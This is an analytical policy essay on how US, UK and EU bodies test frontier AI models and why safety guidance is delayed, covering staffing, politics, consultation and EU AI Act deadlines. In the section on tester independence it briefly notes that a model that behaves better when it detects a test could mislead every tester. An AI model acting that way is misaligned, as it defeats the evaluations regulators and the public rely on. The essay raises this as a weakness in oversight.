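Two tests of a model can back each other up only if they look for the same danger. Under the executive order, the NSA tests cyber capabilities. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, has a wider remit, so it can double-check the NSA on hacking, but the order provides no test to back up CAISI's work on chemical weapons. For those, the relevant figure in the earlier example may be 20%, however many agencies work on AI.

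| Who tests | What is separate | What it has in common with other testers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified tests and intelligence about attackers | Access that the developer offers, for up to 30 days under the order |
| Commerce's centre | Its own staff and tests, including some outside cyber | Access that the developer offers |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models | Its own staff, and ministers who don't answer to the US president | Access that the developer offers, and some methods developed with the Americans |
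| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents, source code and model weights | The developer's own account of how it built the model |

The agencies are most independent of each other in the test questions they use. The NSA's tests are secret, so other testers are unlikely to copy mistakes from them. Commerce has been adding its own tests. In July 2026 its standards institute, NIST, launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Such training could mislead every tester who relies on published questions.

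In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks produced through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test gives agencies a new way to check for a danger that the NSA's cyber tests don't cover. But Scale has sold training data to leading developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. These ties to the industry don't mean the test is lenient, but an agency that wanted a fully independent check would write some questions of its own.

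The testers are much less independent in what they can see, because the NSA, CAISI and the British institute all rely on developers for access. If a developer gives all three an early version less capable than the one it releases, all three will underestimate the danger. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could also mislead them all. These are the invisible flaws in the earlier calculation, and asking a fourth government to test the same version wouldn't reveal them.

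Some models may never reach any tester. O'Brien points out that companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and don't release some at all (Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). O'Brien wants the NSA to consider these internal models too. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA would like access to "all" models, but the scheme is voluntary and the agency can't test a model it hasn't heard about.

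Time is another shared limit. Bearman, also of the institute, notes that outside evaluators working with developers have had trouble reaching firm conclusions because they had so little time. If several agencies test a model during the same 30 days, none of them can run a test that takes 60 days. They could complete more of the shorter tests by dividing them up, but fewer tests would then be checked by a second agency.

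Foreign institutes add most when they don't depend on the same permission as American agencies. The British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024. Working together let them compare results, but it also made it easier for each to adopt the other's assumptions. The British institute's main advantage is political, because an American developer that has persuaded the White House still has to deal with the British government.

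Of the testers in the table, only the EU's AI Office can legally require access, so it has the best chance of finding something the developer left out of its documents. But it may not start testing until the model is on sale, by which time an American test before release could already have prevented harm.

Bearman would also bring in independent evaluators from outside government, since the order gives them no apparent role in the cyber tests and officials may not be able to keep up with the number of new models. The evaluators would help most if the government set standards for their access, as Bearman suggests, because otherwise they would see only what the developer chose to show them.

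Agencies could make better use of their existing independence by testing a model separately and comparing results afterwards. If the NSA tells Commerce's testers on the third day that a model seems harmless, the testers may stop looking for dangers.

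## The case that politics and staffing matter more than structure

The arguments for a lead authority and for overlapping agencies both assume that consultation rules largely determine how quickly and how well a government writes safety guidance. Skeptics think guidance comes out late or weak because political leaders don't want it, industry presses for something milder, or agencies have too few people who understand the technology, and that consultation reveals the trouble rather than causing it.

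Suppose Commerce circulates draft testing guidance and waits two months for the Energy Department's comments. The delay may come from staffing or politics rather than from consultation itself. Energy may have only one chemist who can judge the draft, or a White House aide may have told the department to take its time. If Commerce stopped consulting Energy, the guidance would lack a chemist's opinion in the first case, and in the second the aide could find another department to stall it.

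### The same procedure at different speeds

An early version of American regulatory review fits this view well. In October 1971 the director of OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to submit draft rules and guidelines on the environment, consumer protection, and health and safety for review. *Beyond Structure and Process* (Rudalevige 2017) recounts that the EPA bore almost all of the burden, because the Nixon White House worried about the cost of its rules. The OMB official who dealt with the Food and Drug Administration "simply ignored" the director's memo. OMB had only five people working on the reviews, too few to cover every agency. Rudalevige concludes that structure is necessary but not sufficient, and that a review office also needs staff, expertise and political leverage.

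Review times at OIRA, the office that now does this work, have also changed under the same executive order. The average review took no more than 62 days between 1994 and 2011, then 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). The Environmental Defense Fund's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013) lists the reasons agency employees gave, which included worry within the executive branch about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year, longer and more complex interagency review, and a smaller staff. Each of the three views could therefore explain part of the delay, but the formal procedure can't explain the change by itself because it had stayed the same.

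OIRA's review is also a small part of the total wait, averaging 5.8% of the time for economically significant rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). This figure may understate the effect of consultation, because agencies may spend some of the remaining time consulting informally or trying to prevent objections. Still, it is a reason to look at what happens inside the agency that writes the rule.

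### What a shortage of staff does

*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) uses survival analysis, a method for estimating the time until an event, to study how long OIRA took to review more than 22,000 regulations. Political factors affected the length of reviews, but reviews also took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. At those times the president was less able to speed up even priority rules, so a leader's wish for a quick result may not be enough to get one.

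OIRA's staff fell from 90 to 45 over three decades, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. When the White House is about to change parties, agencies also send it more than twice as many economically significant rules as in non-election years.

A simple queue shows why a busy office is so sensitive to staff cuts. Suppose drafts arrive at random, eight a month on average, and the office can finish ten a month. If handling times follow the same exponential distribution as the reply times in the earlier example, the average draft spends this long in the office:

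1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5 months

If the office loses a tenth of its staff and can finish only nine drafts a month, the average time doubles to one month. In an office that received only four drafts a month, the same cut would raise the average time from about five days to six.

*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) measures how staffing affects the agencies that write the rules. It covers 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Bednar scored each agency's capacity by the size, expertise and experience of its policymaking staff before the president took office, so that the president's hiring couldn't affect the score. The analysis also controlled for each agency's workload, use of contractors, and independence and ideological distance from the president.

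Agencies finished about 64% of the rules by the end of the term. At any given moment, an agency with high capacity (one standard deviation above the mean) was 57% more likely to complete a rule, and one with low capacity (one standard deviation below) was about 26% less likely. Bednar measured the time from when an agency published a proposed rule to when it submitted the final version to OIRA. For rules that went through OIRA, that period excludes both formal reviews, so slow reviews can't account for the difference.

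The results also suggest that presidential control makes little difference when an agency lacks capacity, though this evidence is weaker. Bednar tested the idea on three sets of rules and found a statistically significant result in only one. The study covers formal rules, while much of the safety guidance for frontier models is voluntary. Bednar accepts that capacity and control may work differently for guidance.

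A lack of expertise can also weaken a text, even when nobody has asked for that. In Bednar's example, the EPA used the wrong formula in a rule on kiln emissions, concluded that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of hazardous residue a day, and later had to amend the rule. An AI agency with few specialists could make a similar mistake about how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen.

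### The AI Office's staff and its tasks

In May 2024, the Commission planned for its new AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The office's first tasks included guidelines on banned AI practices, due six months after the AI Act entered into force, and codes of practice for general-purpose models, due after nine. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that in December 2024, less than two months before the first deadline, the office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working specifically on the Act. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people working on the rules within a year.

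The EU AI Office grew during 2025 to more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. But it still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Total staff can therefore be a poor measure of capacity, since hiring more lawyers wouldn't have filled the need for an adviser to evaluate general-purpose models.

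The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect in August 2026, when it also became able to enforce the rules on banned AI practices, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two AI Office units handling compliance and the risks of the most advanced models had 71 people, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. That would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

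The office is understaffed by these outside estimates, but they aren't evidence that the shortage delayed any particular guideline. An official who finishes a draft sooner still has to wait for the other Commission departments.

### Contradictory aims in Washington

Critics who blame political leaders rather than agency structure have plenty of evidence from American policy in 2026. President Trump withdrew one version of Executive Order 14409 in May and signed a milder one on 2 June. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, within a week of signing, he had also told those agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. Four days after that report, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

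The Brennan Center calls the administration's shifting AI policy a "seesaw approach" that has given regulators and companies whiplash. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry even hoped for a return to regulation like President Biden's. In August, lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while the White House worked privately with companies on safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that the president's new task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

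The White House has denied the rivalry that Curi described between Commerce and the White House science office. The administration also finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August, within 90 days of the president signing the order. If the three departments responsible had been too divided to cooperate, they would probably have taken longer. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration didn't publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the departments settled their disagreements or wrote something vague enough to avoid them.

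Staffing is partly a political choice too. The Brennan Center says the administration forced out nearly all senior career officials at CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. If CISA is slow to comment on a cyber test, the cause may be a staff shortage that the president's decisions helped create.

Leaders can also change who directs an agency without changing its legal position. Officials at CAISSI, Commerce's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), though the centre still formally belongs to Commerce. Closer White House control could settle disputes faster, but Bednar warns that agencies may struggle to hire experts as presidential control increases. Guidance could then come faster this year but leave fewer people able to write it later.

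### How consultation lets politics in

People who blame structure can accept most of this evidence and still want fewer agencies consulted, because each consultation gives outside interests another chance to intervene. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by OMB and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the changes, since businesses may focus on rules that OMB already dislikes.

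Outside pressure can also slow a review. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that OIRA could more easily meet its deadlines if it limited meetings with interested groups. The Center also warns that review can become a "fig leaf" for political decisions. A White House that wanted to please a donor could hold up a rule and say that other departments had concerns.

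The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* argues, to the contrary, that any one industry gains less from cultivating OIRA, which handles every subject, than from cultivating a specialised agency. It adds that comments from several agencies make it harder for one interest to dominate.

Some pressure bypasses consultation. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped persuade the president to hold back the May order. Consulting fewer agencies wouldn't have stopped him.

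Structure and staffing also affect each other. In the queue example, a new duty to comment on one more draft a month would double the average wait, just as the staff cut did. In *OIRA*, Sunstein (2013), who had run the office under President Obama, describes its work as largely coordination between agencies and rejects the idea that OIRA itself causes most of the delay. If he's right, hiring more people at OIRA would help only up to a point, because other departments would still have to settle their objections.

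### Predictions that separate the three views

Since the causes can look alike from outside, a fair test has to change one of them and hold the others steady.

| Suspected cause | What should change | What should stay the same | What should happen if the view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The number of bodies consulted | Leaders and staffing | Delay grows as more bodies join |
| Politics | How much leaders want the text | The bodies consulted and staffing | The same bodies work fast on texts that leaders want and slowly on others |
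| Capacity | The number of qualified staff | Leaders and the bodies consulted | Delay falls once the new staff are trained |

The effect of structure is hard to isolate because governments rarely change it alone. Executive Order 14215 brought independent agencies under OIRA review in February 2025, only a month after President Trump took office. Most of the earlier rules available for comparison therefore date from Biden's presidency, which makes the order a poor test of structure. Controversial texts also tend to attract more consultees, and they might have been slow even with only two.

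The politics prediction becomes circular if researchers infer what leaders wanted from how quickly a text came out. They need evidence of what leaders wanted from before the outcome was known, such as a deadline in a signed order or a public promise. For the testing framework, the order's 60-day deadline provides that evidence. The framework still isn't a clean comparison with the May order, because the signed version placed fewer demands on developers and gave everyone less to object to. Bolton and colleagues' findings also complicate the prediction, because an understaffed office may be slow even when leaders want speed.

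The views also predict different kinds of weakening. If structure is to blame, the changes should match the interests of the bodies consulted, so a justice department might add a safeguard while an industry department removes one. If politics is to blame, guidance should shift towards what leaders or their allies want, even when one agency writes it alone. A shortage of experts should produce vague wording and technical mistakes that don't consistently favour anyone.

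The AI Office's 40 new posts could help show in 2027 whether a lack of staff has been delaying its guidelines. If guidelines then get through review by the same Commission departments faster, under the same leadership, the case for blaming staffing will be stronger. But the Digital Omnibus has also given the office more systems to supervise, so researchers would need to count how many of the new staff work on guidelines.

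## Does consultation delay safety guidance?

If consultation slows guidance down, texts reviewed by more bodies should have come out later. Too few AI texts have had legal deadlines to allow a statistical test, but their dates are enough to cast doubt on some explanations for delay.

The table measures lateness from the original due date to the first version that outsiders could read. The exception is the August framework, which nobody has published, so its entry relies on the White House's word alone.

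| Guidance | Deadline | Delivery | Days late | Who had a say | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, when the bans took effect | Content approved 4 February 2025, formal adoption 29 July 2025 | 2 (177 to formal adoption) | Commission departments, member states, the public | Translation, for the formal adoption |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 69 | Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups, plus member states | Participants wanted more time |
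| EU guidelines for general-purpose models | No separate date, but the duties began on 2 August 2025 | 18 July 2025 | None (15 days early) | Commission departments, the public | None needed |
| EU guidelines on high-risk systems | 2 February 2026 | Draft 19 May 2026, no final version announced by 24 November | 106 to the draft, at least 295 to the final text | AI Board, Commission departments, the public (twice) | Stakeholder feedback, legal certainty |
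| Executive Order 14110: rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 0 | White House science office, a council of agencies, the public | None needed |
| Executive Order 14110: guidelines for developers of the most capable models | 26 July 2024 | Draft 26 July 2024, second draft January 2025 | 0 to the draft, no final text when the order ended | Energy, Homeland Security, the public | None given |
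| Executive Order 14409: voluntary framework for frontier models | 1 August 2026 | "Complete by the deadline", according to the White House | 0, as reported | Three lead departments, three White House offices or agencies, three AI companies | None needed |

The number of bodies involved does not reliably predict which texts came late. The rules for federal agencies went through a council drawn from across the US government and came out on time. The EU code of practice was almost ten weeks late, although independent experts drafted it outside the Commission's normal procedure.

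### Ten weeks for the code of practice

The code explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, including how those with the most capable models should assess and reduce systemic risk. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each from the nearly 1,000 participants.

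When the May deadline passed, the Commission explained that participants had asked for more time to comment. The delay came mostly from consulting companies and campaigners, who have no regulatory authority of their own and often want opposite things. Inter-service consultation is an unlikely cause, since the Commission didn't write the text.

The delay left companies 23 days to read the code and prepare before their duties began on 2 August 2025, instead of the 92 they would have had if it had appeared on 2 May. The harm was probably modest, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking those duties until a year later.

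### One procedure, three results

The Commission's three guidelines are a better comparison than the code, because DG CONNECT was responsible for all of them under the same rules of procedure. One was two days late, one came out before the duties it explained took effect, and one was still unfinished more than nine months after its deadline. The rules alone can't explain the differences in timing, just as OIRA's unchanged rules couldn't explain why its reviews slowed down in 2012.

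Length explains some of the delay. The guidelines for general-purpose models are fairly short, while the draft on high-risk systems is 167 pages long, according to page counts relayed by Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. But the guidelines on prohibited practices are about 140 pages long. They also cover policing, workplaces and schools, so they must have interested many of the same departments.

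A staff shortage alone doesn't explain the delay well either. The AI Office had about 85 people when it was finishing the guidelines on prohibited practices and more than 125 during 2025, when it was working on the high-risk guidelines. But it also had more work by then, so staffing could still have contributed.

Two other differences look like more promising explanations. First, the Commission held one four-week public consultation on the prohibited-practices guidelines and never published a draft for comment, but it planned two rounds of consultation on the high-risk guidelines and added a workshop. Second, in early 2025 the bans were about to take effect whether or not the guidelines were ready, whereas by the winter of 2025–26 the Commission had asked legislators to postpone the high-risk rules.

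### The high-risk guidelines, from first consultation to draft

These guidelines concern uses of AI rather than frontier models, but no other delay in AI guidance has left such a full public record.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. One covers regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and the AI components that keep such products safe. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, such as recruitment and law enforcement. Under the draft, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only puts their CVs into a standard format usually isn't.

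Article 6 of the AI Act required the Commission to consult the AI Board and publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of examples by 2 February 2026. That would have given companies six months to prepare for the high-risk rules.

The Commission started consulting in good time. Its first public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*, and ended 199 days before the deadline. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the rules that the guidelines were supposed to explain. In December the AI Office held a workshop to gather more comments from particular sectors, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* (2026).

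By then the Commission could hardly have met the 2 February deadline without dropping its second public consultation, which eventually lasted 65 days. To finish a consultation of that length in time, it would have had to publish the draft by 29 November 2025, and it would still have had no time to read the replies.

The Commission did not publish the guidance by the deadline. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that it then planned to publish a draft by the end of February, and that final adoption could come in March or April, according to the news service MLex. The Commission missed the February date too, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counts as the second missed deadline, though only the first was set by law.

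On 7 May the Parliament and the member states agreed on the Omnibus, and the draft guidelines came out twelve days later. This timing could mean that the Commission no longer felt much urgency once it knew the rules would be late, or just that it had finished the draft.

The second consultation was meant to close on 23 June (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but the Commission extended it by a month, to 23 July. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), written in mid-June, already gives the new date, as does the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk rules would have started to apply ten days after the consultation closed.

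The guidelines don't appear to be final yet. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt them by the end of 2026, which would make them up to 332 days late. The European Commission's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), doesn't mention them. Neither does the list of developments in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), though that issue, published on 24 November, covers a draft template for a different high-risk duty.

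### What officials blamed, and what they left out

Officials have given two reasons for the delay, stakeholder feedback and legal certainty. According to Duball, a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the timetable had changed so the Commission could take in as much stakeholder feedback as possible. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general of DG CONNECT, told a parliamentary committee on 26 January that the Omnibus would give the Commission "a bit more time" to work on guidelines, specifications or standards.

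The first reason is believable but incomplete. The Commission had held most of the feedback since July 2025 and was not required to collect more in December. It may have decided that a better text was worth missing the deadline. The draft had 148 pages on the eight listed areas, so hospitals, banks and police forces had plenty to comment on.

Companies needed the guidelines for legal certainty, but that doesn't explain the delay. Legal certainty makes more sense as a reason to wait for the Omnibus. Andrews notes that the proposal would also have simplified what counts as high-risk, so guidelines adopted in February might have needed rewriting by the summer.

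Barnes & Thornburg adds that some member states had struggled to appoint their enforcers. That made the Act harder to enforce, but it seems unlikely to have stopped officials in Brussels from finishing a draft.

None of these explanations mentions disagreement between Commission departments, and there is no public evidence that consultation between them caused the delay. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, because many departments have a "legitimate interest" in a text on medical devices, border control, recruitment and credit scoring, and each had reason to argue about the examples in its own field. But the Commission hasn't published when DG CONNECT consulted the other departments, how they replied or whether any objected.

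The formal procedure can explain only a small part of the time the guidelines took. The time limits for departments and commissioners add up to about three weeks, while the Commission took 305 days from the end of its first consultation to publish a draft. Even two full rounds of formal consultation would account for only about a seventh of that. The formal round may not have happened yet, since the rules require it before adoption and the May text was a draft for public comment. If departments did hold up the guidelines, they probably did so in informal talks about the drafting, for which the rules set no time limit.

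Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser, gave Andrews a more political account. She said the delay created the impression that the Commission had been concentrating on the Omnibus rather than on meeting the Act's requirements. This is an outsider's impression, but unlike the official reasons, it explains why the guidelines on prohibited practices, written by a smaller office, were almost on time.

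### How late guidance became a reason to postpone the rules

Guidelines aren't binding, so a delay of a few months might have done little harm on its own. Its larger effect was to support the argument that companies shouldn't have to follow rules nobody had explained to them. Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. The industry group Chamber of Progress asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

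The argument worked, at least partly. The Omnibus delayed the rules for the eight listed areas by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Andrews, the Commission was still promising in the summer of 2025 to keep to the original timetable.

The proposal came out in November, so the missed deadline the following February can't have caused it and could only have helped it pass. Duball says the Commission's lag played a "key role" in the law's fast passage, which seems right, because legislators had to finish before August or let the rules apply without guidance. Barnes & Thornburg overstates the lag's role by describing the postponement as a result of the delayed guidelines.

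Technical standards mattered at least as much. A company that follows the official standards can presume that its system meets the Act's requirements, but following guidelines gives no such presumption. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The Omnibus cites the late standards as one of its reasons. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about eighteen months after the original deadline.

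CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies that work by seeking consensus. Their delay fits Scharpf's account of joint decisions better than anything known about the Commission's departments does. But the delay was in writing standards with industry, so having fewer departments comment on a guideline wouldn't have shortened it.

Postponing the rules also reduced the pressure to finish the guidelines. If the Commission adopts them at the end of 2026, companies using AI in the listed areas will have eleven months to prepare instead of the six in the original plan. But people who might have had stronger protection from August 2026, such as job applicants whom a faulty program ranks too low, will wait sixteen months longer for it. Caroli pointed out that companies also faced a difficulty, because until the Omnibus passed they had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing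 whether the date would move.

### The hundred deadlines of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, is the best evidence that many agencies can work to a timetable. It gave dozens of agencies AI tasks with deadlines and required most of the lead agencies to consult or coordinate with others. A year later, the White House reported that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

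That was the administration's own count, but outsiders can check the main texts. OMB had 150 days to tell federal agencies how to manage the risks of the AI they used. It had to coordinate with the White House science office and consult a new council of agencies. It also took public comments for about a month and published the final text on day 150.

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developers in coordination with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It published a final guide to the risks of generative AI on the last day. That day its AI Safety Institute, the testing centre that became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, issued only a draft of its guidelines for preventing misuse of the most capable models. A second draft followed in January 2025, days before the revocation.

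The length of the delay depends on whether a draft counts as finished. The White House treated the task as complete when the first draft came out. By that standard, the EU's high-risk guidelines would have been complete in May 2026, 106 days late. The US misuse guidelines would have been 178 days late when the order ended if only final texts counted.

The binding parts of the order moved more slowly. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. In September it proposed another that would make developers of very powerful models report regularly on their training and safety tests. Neither was final when President Trump took office, almost fifteen months after the order. The order required Commerce only to propose the cloud rule within 90 days, so no agency had missed a deadline for it.

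The record of executive orders also looks better than the EU's because the people who set the deadlines work closely with those who have to meet them. They can avoid dates that agencies consider hopeless, and work can start before the order is signed. OMB released its draft guidance two days after President Biden signed the order, so most of the writing happened before the 150 days began. The Parliament and the member states negotiated the AI Act's deadlines when the AI Office, which had to meet them, barely existed.

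### What ordinary American rules show

Research on American rulemaking covers thousands of texts rather than seven. *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), which Curtis Copeland wrote for ACUS, documented the slowdown in OIRA's reviews up to early 2013 described earlier. The study combined OIRA's records with interviews of senior employees in eleven departments and agencies.

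In interviews, employees told Copeland that OIRA sometimes wanted to see a draft informally, or to approve its submission, before the agency formally sent it in. The official records don't count this time, so the published averages understate how long agencies waited. Any attempt to time the Commission's procedure from its formal steps has the same problem.

The averages can also mislead about when the delay happened, because they count each review in the year it ends. A rule that entered review in March 2012 and left in March 2013 counts as a one-year review in the 2013 average, though most of the wait was in 2012. Some of the jump in early 2013 may have come from OIRA clearing rules it had held back before the November 2012 election, which would fit the employees' complaint about election-year caution.

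Employees also blamed more complicated coordination between agencies, so Copeland's study gives some direct support to the view that consultation slows rules. The size of that effect can't be measured from OIRA's records, which show when a rule arrived and when it left, but not how long the office spent waiting for another department.

The broader claim that procedure has made American agencies slow is known as the "ossification thesis". Its supporters say that courts, Congress and presidents have added so many steps since the 1970s that agencies take years to finish a rule or give up on it. Yackee and Yackee (2010) tested this in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, using federal rulemaking records from 1983 to 2006. They found little sign that the added procedures stopped agencies from issuing rules or, in most cases, from issuing them promptly.

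A second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, a period that begins well before most of the extra steps existed. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them as steps were added. Yackee and Yackee found mixed and fairly weak evidence of this.

The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and nobody had expected procedure to delay them. The complaint was always about the few important and disputed rules. An average over thousands of routine rules could hide a serious delay in those few. The studies also provide little evidence about rules that an agency never started because it expected too much trouble.

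Pierce's objection matters for AI because guidance on frontier models is rarely routine. The findings still weaken the simplest argument against consultation, that each extra step reliably adds months, because those delays should have been visible in two decades of records. It seems more likely that procedure does most of its harm when somebody powerful wants to use it to stall, as Copeland's employees also described.

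### Why the August framework was on time

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that, according to an official, the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was "complete by the deadline" of 60 days. That deadline should have been hard to meet, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had equal responsibility for the framework, had to consult three others and had no rule for settling disagreements.

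If that's true, joint responsibility didn't prevent a quick result. It helped that all the bodies involved answer to the president, who had set the deadline in a signed order after the Mythos models alarmed banks and security officials. The AI Board, by comparison, consists of representatives of 27 governments, and the Commission can't give them orders. Some of the work had probably begun before June, since an earlier version of the order already contained a scheme for early access to models.

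The framework's voluntary status made agreement easier. A department may fight a binding rule that would limit what it or the companies it works with can do, but it has less reason to fight a scheme that any developer can ignore. Voluntary guidance also doesn't need the long public process that held up Commerce's two proposed rules under the Biden order.

Keeping the work secret probably saved more time than anything else in the procedure. The departments held no public consultation, though Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The EU's second round of consultation on the high-risk guidelines took 65 days, longer than the US departments had for the whole job. The departments also didn't have to translate the text or prepare answers to outside lawyers looking for mistakes.

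But OMB's 2024 guidance shows that secrecy isn't essential. OMB put the guidance through a council of agencies, took public comments and still issued it on time. OMB had 150 days and a draft ready at the start, so a published framework might well have been possible by the autumn of 2026 if the White House had wanted one.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check the claim that the framework was finished on time. The White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official told Axios that discussions with industry about "next steps" were under way, and a meeting to go through the text with companies was planned for the following day. "Complete" may therefore have meant that the departments had agreed on a document, which they can do quickly if they leave the difficult questions for later. The framework could settle the hypothetical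 dispute over testing time described earlier, or it could omit the issue.

A fairer comparison with the EU would use the date when people who need the guidance can read it. A few large developers may have been able to read it in August. Everyone else, including smaller companies unsure whether a future model might be covered, still had no text in mid-October, about 75 days after the deadline. The order never required publication, so the framework wasn't legally late. The EU's high-risk guidelines were legally late, but by then any company in Europe had been able to read the draft for five months.

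## Does consultation weaken safety guidance?

Departments can meet a deadline by dropping whatever somebody objects to, so a text published on time, like the August framework, may also be weak. Consultation is at least partly responsible for a change between drafts if another agency wanted it, but if a company or a political adviser did, the text might have changed just as much without consultation between agencies.

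Executive Order 14409 is the best place to start, because someone leaked the version that President Trump declined to sign in May 2026.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

The agencies first fought over who should test models. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Days later, Commerce's testing centre, then called CAISI, removed the announcement from its website. Nobody told the staff why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, as reported in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026).

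Meanwhile, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that one person called the dispute a "knife fight".

Both sides had a reasonable case. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Defense One (2026), and national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate any model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The Next Web reported that Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should take part in assessments but not control them, because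 the NSA isn't the right body to judge chemical and biological risks.

The draft that leaked later in May neither included an intelligence evaluation centre nor put Commerce's centre in charge. The NSA's director would decide which models the order covered, in consultation with several officials, including the director of NIST, the parent institute of Commerce's centre. The tests would cover only cyber capabilities, where the NSA's claim to expertise was strongest.

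Commerce's resistance probably helped stop the intelligence centre. If so, an agency's objection removed something from federal AI policy, though it isn't clear that the centre was ever in a draft of the order. There may also have been an earlier, much stronger draft, which The Next Web says gave CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. The leaked text does neither. Either The Next Web's description is wrong or officials dropped far more before the leak than after it.

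### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).
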